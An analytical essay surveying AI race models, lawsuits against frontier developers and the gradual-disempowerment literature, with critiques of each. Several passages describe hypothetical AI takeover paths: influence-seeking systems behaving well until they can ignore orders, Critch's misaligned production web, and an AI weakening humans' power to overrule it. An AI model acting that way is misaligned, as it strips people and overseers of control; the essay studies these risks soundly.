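*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends this reasoning to any number of teams and any degree of caution. In its five-variable model, teams race to build the first powerful AI, which either succeeds or causes a disaster.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. It's also the probability that the AI succeeds if that team wins.
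- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a competitor's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- *μ* is the importance of capability. When it is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. Each team values its own success at 1, a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

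The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a competitor is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the cost:

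*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
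|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger in this model, and so does making capability more important. If *μ* were 2 instead of 1, two teams with full enmity and no knowledge would take every precaution. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams skip precautions and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

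More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close takes risks to stay ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for their models, so they know much more about one another.

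No team in the model wants a disaster, and competition doesn't eliminate any team before the race ends. Fear of losing is enough to make them careless, so the model is a clear example of anticipatory adjustment. But people can change how many teams there are and how hostile they are to one another, so the danger is unchosen only if everyone treats those things as fixed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge.

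The model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a careless release can drive away customers or bring in regulators long before anyone wins. That gives developers a reason for caution that the model leaves out. But the model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, when real developers may convince themselves that theirs is safe.

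### The case that AI's future is already fixed

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a more sweeping argument on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. On this view, AI agents that can do entire jobs without people are inevitable, and a company can only decide whether to build them itself or wait for someone else to.

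Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, had already reasoned that if invention worked this way, a rerun of history would produce very similar inventions in a very similar order.

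Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact with each other have developed much the same institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a monarchy with cities, taxes, irrigation and a professional army. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power it needed first became available around 2020.

They accept that countries have restricted some technologies, but think this works only when there are good substitutes or when the advantages are slow to arrive. Countries that restrict nuclear power can burn gas instead, but nuclear weapons have no substitute. Human cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, while full automation would give it one quickly. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. A country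 that refused such machines would soon fall far behind.

The aluminium example is good evidence of high replaceability. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult, so their success doesn't show what would have happened if the American and French governments had banned the work. They were also in their early twenties and needed only modest equipment, whereas few companies can afford to train a frontier model. It is much easier to find and regulate five companies with enormous data centres than every young chemist in two countries.

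In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that societies often leave useful inventions unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Roman builders made very durable concrete, but later builders lost the recipe for almost two thousand years. These examples refute the claim that every society develops the same things in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the claim about competition, because the Aztecs had no rivals with wagons until the Spanish arrived.

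Renewable energy is a better example for Drago. Solar and wind power used to cost far more than coal, but governments and investors paid to develop them because they were worried about the climate. Both are now often competitive on price. People therefore changed which technology had the economic advantage. Drago hopes investors could do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. This might work for a while, but it would have to keep working as AI improved, and the example of the thousand robots suggests why that could be difficult.

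Drago also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people don't develop wasn't decisive enough. This isn't quite fair, because anyone could rank technologies by their likely advantage beforehand and then see which ones countries gave up. But Barnett and colleagues don't do this, and they explain cloning only after the fact.

Drago finds it odd that Mechanize recruits engineers to bring about something inevitable. But Barnett and colleagues say only that full automation will happen eventually. They think an engineer can make it happen sooner, and they want that because they expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth.

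This reply is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the essay to argue that nobody is deciding to speed up AI. Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can slow progress and effort can speed it up, so they accept that people can affect the pace. Even if full automation were certain, whether it arrived in 2032 or 2062 would greatly affect how well people understood and prepared for it. Someone who believes it is inevitable therefore still has a reason to want safety measures finished first.

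Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an exchange with Barnett that the essay ignores the possibility that new technology could make humanity better at acting together. Kulveit sees a race between people who build such technology and people who try to make human labour worthless. But coordination might take centuries to improve enough, while AI could replace most workers within decades.

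Kulveit also pointed to a comment Barnett wrote two years before the essay. In it, Barnett described people handing power to AI systems whose values later drifted away from human ones. Barnett thought this would be very bad but perhaps avoidable, because people could use AI to predict the problem and suggest solutions. The essay doesn't mention using AI this way. Kulveit suspected that Barnett and colleagues were rationalising their work, but their motives don't show whether their argument is sound.

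Barnett replied that the change of view was smaller than it seemed. Barnett opposes AI systems seizing power by force but would welcome a peaceful transfer in which they gained legal rights and people willingly gave them control. If that transfer gave AI systems decisive power, it would still be a takeover in the broad sense. At least one person in the industry therefore hopes for such an outcome, though one person's hope is far from a decision that it should happen.

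### Leaders who want to go faster

Some people with much more power than Barnett also want speed, contrary to the claim that every developer would prefer to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Donald Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

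Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that some other chief executives, however, have supported slower development so that safety measures can catch up. It's hard to know how much such statements mean, because a company gives up nothing by saying that it would slow down if everyone else did. A company that lobbied for a law to slow down both itself and its competitors would give better evidence of what it wants.

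One enthusiast can be enough to start a race. In the two-developer game, suppose that one developer likes going fast whatever the other does, while the other has the stag hunt payoffs and would go slowly if its partner did too. Because the enthusiast goes fast, the cautious developer gets 1 by going fast and 0 by going slowly, so it goes fast too. Only the cautious developer can truthfully say that competition left it little choice. An observer who saw both companies racing might wrongly conclude that neither wanted to.

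However, the cautious developer chose to enter the industry. Its founders may have expected a race and decided to join it, perhaps because they trusted themselves more than the people already there. That may have been reasonable, but it was their decision, and it added another team to the race. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs takes a harsher view of such motives. In its complaint against OpenAI, it blames a long list of harms on the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they imply that OpenAI wanted to win the race and could have stayed out of it.

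Several decisions that sped up AI were also too unusual for competition to explain easily. Drago notes that Google published the design behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. Many OpenAI employees didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed when the company released it. Somebody else might have done all this a few years later, but AI would then have had a few years less of heavy investment.

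### Who could bind the developers

The claim that nobody can bind every developer is much more plausible for the world than for a single country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that legislatures, agencies and courts often change incentives within a country by making the same rules for everyone. The biggest obstacle is usually regulators' lack of money and expertise. If American law required a certain test before every release, running it would no longer put a company behind its American competitors.

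American states are already trying to impose limits. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing AI that improves itself unless it can ensure that such AI shares human values. Connecticut took a milder approach in May with a law that includes protections for whistleblowers on frontier models, as the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* notes. Whistleblowers don't slow development themselves, but they can tell regulators when a company breaks its promises.

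After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesman said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. He also said that AI policy should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". This is a reasonable position for a company that doesn't want to be the only developer to slow down. But a company that holds it is assuming that a government could bind the whole industry, at least within the United States, so it can't also claim that nobody has the power to decide.

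Agreement is harder between countries because they have no government above them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has said the United States would build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed".

Far fewer countries would have to agree than in most treaties, though, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race. Verification would be difficult but possibly manageable, because training the most capable models currently takes very large data centres, which inspectors can find. Better algorithms may eventually allow developers to use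 smaller ones.

Countries could also use threats to restrain their rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Countries would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If it worked, countries could slow one another down without a treaty or a world government. But a country that wrongly suspected a secret project might attack and start a war, and the threat would weaken once developers no longer needed big data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether countries should try it and much prefer negotiated agreements.

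### How talk of a race can start one

Countries may race because they believe that a race has already begun. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investments supported the view that China was racing to build AGI. They conclude that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If American leaders announce that they must beat China, Chinese leaders have more reason to hurry, and their response then seems to confirm that China was racing.

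The stag hunt shows how this could happen without any change in the technology. If a country sees a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, its expected payoff is 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing. If alarming speeches lower that estimate to 40%, the payoffs fall to 1.2 and 1.4, so the country starts to race. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. So people who fear the effects of such talk assume either that countries aren't yet in a prisoner's dilemma or that the talk also changes what countries think they would gain by winning.

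Talk of an AI race can also prevent rules that would slow everyone down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must remove safety rules to win at AI. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in March 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters argued that the country might otherwise lose to China. The measure didn't become law.

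Abiri argues that this policy rests on three assumptions: that a country can keep its lead, that rules slow innovation, and that racing makes a country safer. The evidence is strongest against the first. According to figures from 2025, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules may therefore gain only a few months' advantage. But the same figures should worry a country that wants to slow down alone, since it would lose its lead just as quickly.

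Abiri is less convincing on innovation. Clear rules may attract investors, and environmental standards may have helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, but both companies also benefited from generous government support. Some safety rules will slow AI down, and any rule meant to give people more time must do so.

The political argument is stronger, because it concerns how the lack of rules arises. Abiri says that companies like freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories, so both have reasons to repeat the claim that regulation means defeat. If a company persuades legislators to reject a rule on AI, neither the company nor the legislators can then cite the lack of regulation as proof that nobody could have slowed AI down. Companies that lobbied for the rule and lost have a much better excuse.

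### Five developers in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

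The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to public health or people's enjoyment of shared spaces and property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including the use of AI systems to improve themselves and the development of AGI. Swenson adds that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. No court had ruled on any of these claims by mid-November.

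The plaintiffs also use the executives' own warnings as evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Such statements make it hard for the companies to deny that they foresaw the danger, but don't prove that the companies intended it or that any of them could have prevented it alone.

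A company might answer that the others would have built the same models without it. Courts have not always accepted that kind of defence. When several factories pollute a river, for example, a judge may order one to stop even if its share alone would have done little harm. The plaintiffs avoid much of this difficulty by suing five developers together. If a judge granted the order they want, none of the five would fall behind the others by obeying it.

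Such an order wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the defendants could argue that stopping American companies would only let the Chinese ones catch up. The judge might also decide that a law against unfair business practices doesn't allow a court to halt a whole field of research. That would leave it to Congress or the California legislature to write a law for the purpose.

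## How human influence could fade as AI replaces participation

Even if a court or a legislature slowed the development of new models, companies and governments could keep handing work to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025, argues that incremental progress could be enough to cost people their influence over the economy, culture and the state. The argument makes six claims:

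1. Economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by steering them on purpose, for example by voting and shopping, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
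5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, humans could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The second claim distinguishes explicit control from implicit control. A customer who leaves Marlow, the invented cargo insurer, because it rejects honest claims is using explicit control. Marlow's claims handlers had implicit control. The company had to pay them enough to stay, and if a director had told them to reject every claim from a flooded port, some would have refused or called a newspaper. Replacing them with AI agents that carry out such orders removes that obstacle, although nobody at Marlow thought of the handlers as a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because they have never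 seen a society without it.

The third claim is less obvious for votes than for strikes. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they have a lot of influence in most democracies. But those democracies still depend on most of their citizens to work, pay taxes and obey the law, and no democracy has yet had to survive without relying on people for these things.

### Wages, ideas and taxes

Most people get their money by working, and companies make what people will pay for. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites American figures in which consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has been about 60% of it for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI might be able to do the new tasks as well. People would then lose their wages, and unless they had another income, companies would have little reason to make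 what they wanted. Wages might also be misleading in the meantime. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last.

Employers have reasons to replace people even without strong competition. They pay taxes and social contributions on human staff and must follow rules on wages and safety, while few such rules apply to AI. A new underwriter needs years of training, but a company can copy a trained model for the cost of computing power. And a student who thinks AI will soon price cargo insurance won't spend years learning to do it, which leaves insurers with fewer underwriters and more reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can begin before AI can do the job.

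One account of culture treats ideas, habits and beliefs as spreading from person to person and competing for followers. Some help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, and others harm them. But an idea that depends on people to spread it can do only so much damage before too few of them are left. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost died out. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and also passed ideas to one another, an ideology could keep spreading even after it had ruined the people who held it.

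An early and fairly harmless example appeared in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney lasted partly because language models reproduce it so easily. But humans still decided the outcome, since people made Sydney famous and companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from returning.

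Governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with automated forces might remove that check. AI could also help a government predict and prevent protests.

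Political scientists call a country that lives on oil money or similar income a rentier state. Its citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and the government can spend the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. Taxes from AI companies could have the same effect. This isn't inevitable, since Norway has enormous oil revenue and remains a democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still needs its people to work. AI could make a government even less dependent on its citizens than oil can, because AI could also do the work of police officers.

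### Rich but powerless

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer and safer than they are today while their share of influence shrinks. Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in that position. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to propose and draft laws and to explain existing ones. The economy might grow quickly, with more and more of the growth going into computing centres that benefited no one.

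In the absolute form, people can't meet their basic needs even while the economy thrives. Suppose a family's income doubles, but food and electricity cost five times as much because AI companies want the same land and power. The family is much poorer, though films and games may cost almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

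The absolute form doesn't follow from the relative one. A much larger economy could keep everyone alive with a tiny fraction of its output. People would starve only if whoever controlled the economy refused to give them that fraction, or if nobody could redirect it to them.

Using one system to repair another can reduce people's influence in a different way, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would prevent poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government would now live on its payments, giving it more power over them. If the state protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read and believe. If voters got more direct control of the state, its policies would depend more on whatever AI had already done to voters' opinions. Kulveit and colleagues add that harm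 can spread between these systems as easily as help, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence both legislators and public attitudes for decades.

Shifting a burden to a sound institution is still better than leaving it unmet. State pensions make millions of people depend on the government, but governments rarely cut them much because pensioners vote. This arrangement fails only if the state stops being accountable to its citizens.

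### What people can measure

Several researchers described slow losses of control before 2025. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes what might happen if nobody works out how to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Part of the problem is that some goals are hard to measure. A campaign can use trial and error to find out what makes Bob vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well.

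In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets better at improving whatever it can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for humans to work out, and AI has to make those as well.

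Christiano also describes a more dramatic scenario, in which AI systems seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because scoring well is a good way to get it. Such systems would be useful and well behaved until society could no longer recover if they all failed together, and a war or a cyberattack might then set off the collapse. Humans might also lose control quietly, when a general gives an order and discovers that the automated army ignores it. Unlike the version about measurement, this one requires AI systems with aims of their own and a training process that selects them. One reader objected that Christiano's mild wording hides how much force is involved, since by then every army that mattered would be robotic.

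### The production web, step by step

Critch's story of the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives the slow loss of control a definite sequence. With a few details from its later variants, it goes like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that reads a business's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them, and even settle quarrels.
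2. Businesses that keep human managers fall behind, so most of the others adopt the software.
3. The most automated businesses, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, close deals with one another faster than with anyone else. Together with robotic factories, they can soon supply everything they need without help from outside.
4. One of them develops software that does engineering, including improvements to the management software. The remaining staff leave with generous payments.
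5. Human-run banks are too slow for these businesses, which switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the records they used to follow.
6. Goods are so cheap that courts can't find any harm to consumers. Countries with strict rules see others booming and relax their own.
7. People eventually agree that the businesses are working against them, but by then they depend on them for basic needs. Governments can't shut them down without a civil war, and the businesses go on to use up the farmland, water and oxygen.

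Critch compares a robust agent-agnostic process like this one to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than keeping one person away. Competitive pressure keeps automation going in a similar way, because whichever company automates first, the others have a reason to follow. In a faster version of the scenario, a company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and within 150 days automated organisations have deals with almost every major company.

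Putting a person in charge of a step may not change the result either. In another of Critch's stories, two hostile countries each build a system to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a false alarm destroys everyone. In the other, officers make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, so the false alarm has the same effect. Critch concludes that the countries need to change their relationship as well as the machines.

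The production web is less inevitable than its numbered steps make it seem. One reader objects in a review that the scenario assumes businesses nearly always make the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may turn against automation. Step 6 depends on a legal standard based mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and legislators could replace it. Step 7 requires businesses to stop caring whether they serve anyone. To explain why they would, Critch supposes that their real objectives are opaque results of training, tuned to whatever was productive in the early years. The companies' AI is therefore misaligned from the start, though nobody finds out until late.

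*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents the accumulative hypothesis, that many smaller harms could gradually weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Most writing on the subject instead expects one decisive catastrophe. In a scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Society might survive any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

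Gradual disempowerment could happen in a peaceful and prosperous society, without the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario. That scenario also includes criminals, bioterrorists and governments that spy on their citizens. They all intend the harm they do, but not the collapse.

### Whether people would fight back

A society that is losing control may notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment* include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of control leads to more, and leave out balancing feedback, which pushes back harder as things get worse. Jedlička says this makes the people in these accounts almost passive onlookers.

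English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and campaigners have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt AI training data. Jedlička expects more resistance because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government can control both AI and what people say about it. Human influence is therefore unlikely to decline uniformly across the world.

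Predictions can also change what people do. Talk of an AI race may help start one, but a prediction that humans will lose control could prevent that outcome, because people who believe it may organise to keep control. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the feared technology exists.

These accounts address resistance, but they mostly assume it fails and offer little on when it might succeed. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses strikes, boycotts and protests, and argues that AI would weaken them. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and expects some countries to slow down and then fall behind.

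The Luddites lost after the British government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after striking for almost five months, because the studios still needed them. A strike relies on implicit control, the influence workers have because they are needed, so it loses force as AI learns the job. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when most people have suffered least and have the least reason to join. Votes depend less directly on anyone's labour, and so do lawsuits such as those that American states and nonprofits brought against AI developers in 2026.

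Jedlička acknowledges that a backlash might fail. A government might suppress it and become stronger, or human influence might fade for decades before an unexpected uprising. But open conflict would make it much harder to say that nobody chose the result, because a government that crushed a movement to keep humans in charge would have chosen it.

### Who would own everything

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their wages and still keep their wealth. By default, humans would own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could make more copies, and competition among the copies would push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. People could have AI systems invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI earned.

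A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that competition also pushes companies' prices towards their costs, yet some companies make a profit and grow very large. The co-author added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another reader pointed out that such rules would restrict AI investors at least as much as human ones.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on taxes. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AI systems own 1%. Human wealth grows by 5% a year, while AI wealth grows by 25% because AI systems invest better and consume less. The two would be equal after about 26 years. Now suppose that a government takes half of the AI systems' gains each year and gives the money to people. If *H* is human wealth and *A* is AI wealth, then after one year:

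new *H* = 1.05*H* + 0.125*A*

new *A* = 1.125*A*

The ratio of *H* to *A* falls towards 0.125/(1.125 − 1.05), or about 1.67, so people always keep at least 62.5% of all wealth, even though AI systems are far better investors. This supports Davidson, but only as long as the government collects the tax and pays it out. If it stopped, the human share of wealth would start to shrink again. Pensioners may starve if they lose their pensions, whereas workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, as the co-author noted.

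Davidson accepts that wealth would probably become very concentrated. Many people own little or nothing, and an average share of 62.5% wouldn't help them if a few thousand families held it all.

### Kings, presidents and honest advisers

Owning something on paper also doesn't guarantee control over it. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king could once spend much of the money as he liked. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name today, but he has no say in how the government uses the money.

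Another reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, James II was deposed, and the American and French revolutions gave later monarchs reason to give way. That history looks less like a drift than a series of seizures by people who wanted the power. The final stage was quieter. British monarchs still have the right to refuse to approve an act of Parliament, but none has used it since 1708. The example shows that a formal power can become empty, but it is weak evidence that this happens without a struggle.

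Davidson finds it hard to see how the American president, the Chinese leader and the heads of AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were aligned. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements.

Kulveit answers that an institution's AI would serve the institution rather than its leader. If the American government's AI served the state as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. An AI that served the president personally would put the country on its way to dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another co-author suggests that leaders might see it coming and carry on anyway. Some would accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and left everything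 to their AI afterwards, and others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson replies that a leader with aligned AI wouldn't need such a bargain, because the AI could keep representing the leader's interests.

Good advice doesn't always lead to action. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades but have acted slowly. An ordinary person's AI adviser might also be much weaker than the thousands of AI systems working for a government or a large company. But relying on an adviser isn't in itself a loss of power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference as harmful when it distorts a person's picture of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't really their own. The study also warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the people in those teams had been disempowered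 in this way.

Davidson then tries to build a better case for gradual disempowerment. The scenario has about twenty frontier developers and several rival blocs of countries. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them, and they come to think it fair for AI to pursue its own interests. Each person has to use AI that gives them a little value and diverts more than 99% to its own ends, because anyone who refuses gets even less. Countries can't agree to stop because neither side's AI can confirm that the other's is trustworthy without a deep inspection, which both governments forbid.

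Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The most distinctive version of the thesis depends on AI being misaligned enough to neglect people but not enough to seize power. That state might not last, because people could use millions of AIs to improve alignment while human influence was still fading.

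Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even with AI systems that are aligned in the usual sense, meaning that they do what their developers want and handle conflicts tolerably well. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whom the AI serves. If it serves owners and officials faithfully, Davidson is probably right that they would keep their power. Most people could still lose theirs, but humanity would not be disempowered and AI would not have taken over. A small group of people would also be able to choose what happened next.

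### What would remain without competition

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses selection to explain why people don't refuse to delegate to AI. Companies and states that keep humans involved are eventually replaced by those that don't. The six claims don't mention competition, which raises the question of how much of the argument would hold without it.

Nothing could outcompete a single world government that ran every industry, but it might still replace its officials and soldiers with AI because AI was cheaper and didn't strike, take bribes or question orders. Its citizens would lose the leverage that comes from being needed, as citizens of rentier states do. People might also prefer an endlessly patient AI companion to a tired friend. Selection among organisations would end, but it would continue in culture, where ideas compete for attention. A world government could therefore prevent what Assadi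 calls an evolutionary future without preventing gradual disempowerment.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another way human influence could fade without competition. It argues that a single AI system with the goal of serving human welfare could find it rational to weaken people's ability to overrule it, because its measure of welfare might count that loss as very small. People would keep their formal authority but lose the power to use it. Someone would still have chosen this outcome, namely the AI system.

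Competition therefore explains why institutions would replace people, and why those who saw the danger might continue anyway, better than it explains why people would then lose influence. Measures that address only competition could do nothing to prevent that loss, as the last column of this comparison suggests.

| Process | What drives it | Do AI systems need goals of their own? | Who decides what | What would stop it |
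|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among organisations | Organisations that delegate more grow faster | No | Managers decide how much to delegate; customers, investors and governments decide whom to support | Removing the advantage of delegating, or binding all competitors |
| Selection of AI systems | Some systems spread faster than others | No, but selection may favour systems that have them | Developers and buyers decide which systems to copy, unless the systems copy themselves | Control over copying, and buyers who recognise and reject harmful traits |
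| Structural risk | Incentives and expectations, such as the fear of falling behind | No | Each company or country decides its own pace; governments can change the incentives | Trust, enforceable agreements or laws that change the payoffs |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing human work and cooperation | No, but such goals could make it worse | Employers, officials and consumers decide where AI replaces people; governments decide who receives income and rights | Limits on replacement, or institutions that still answer to people they don't need |

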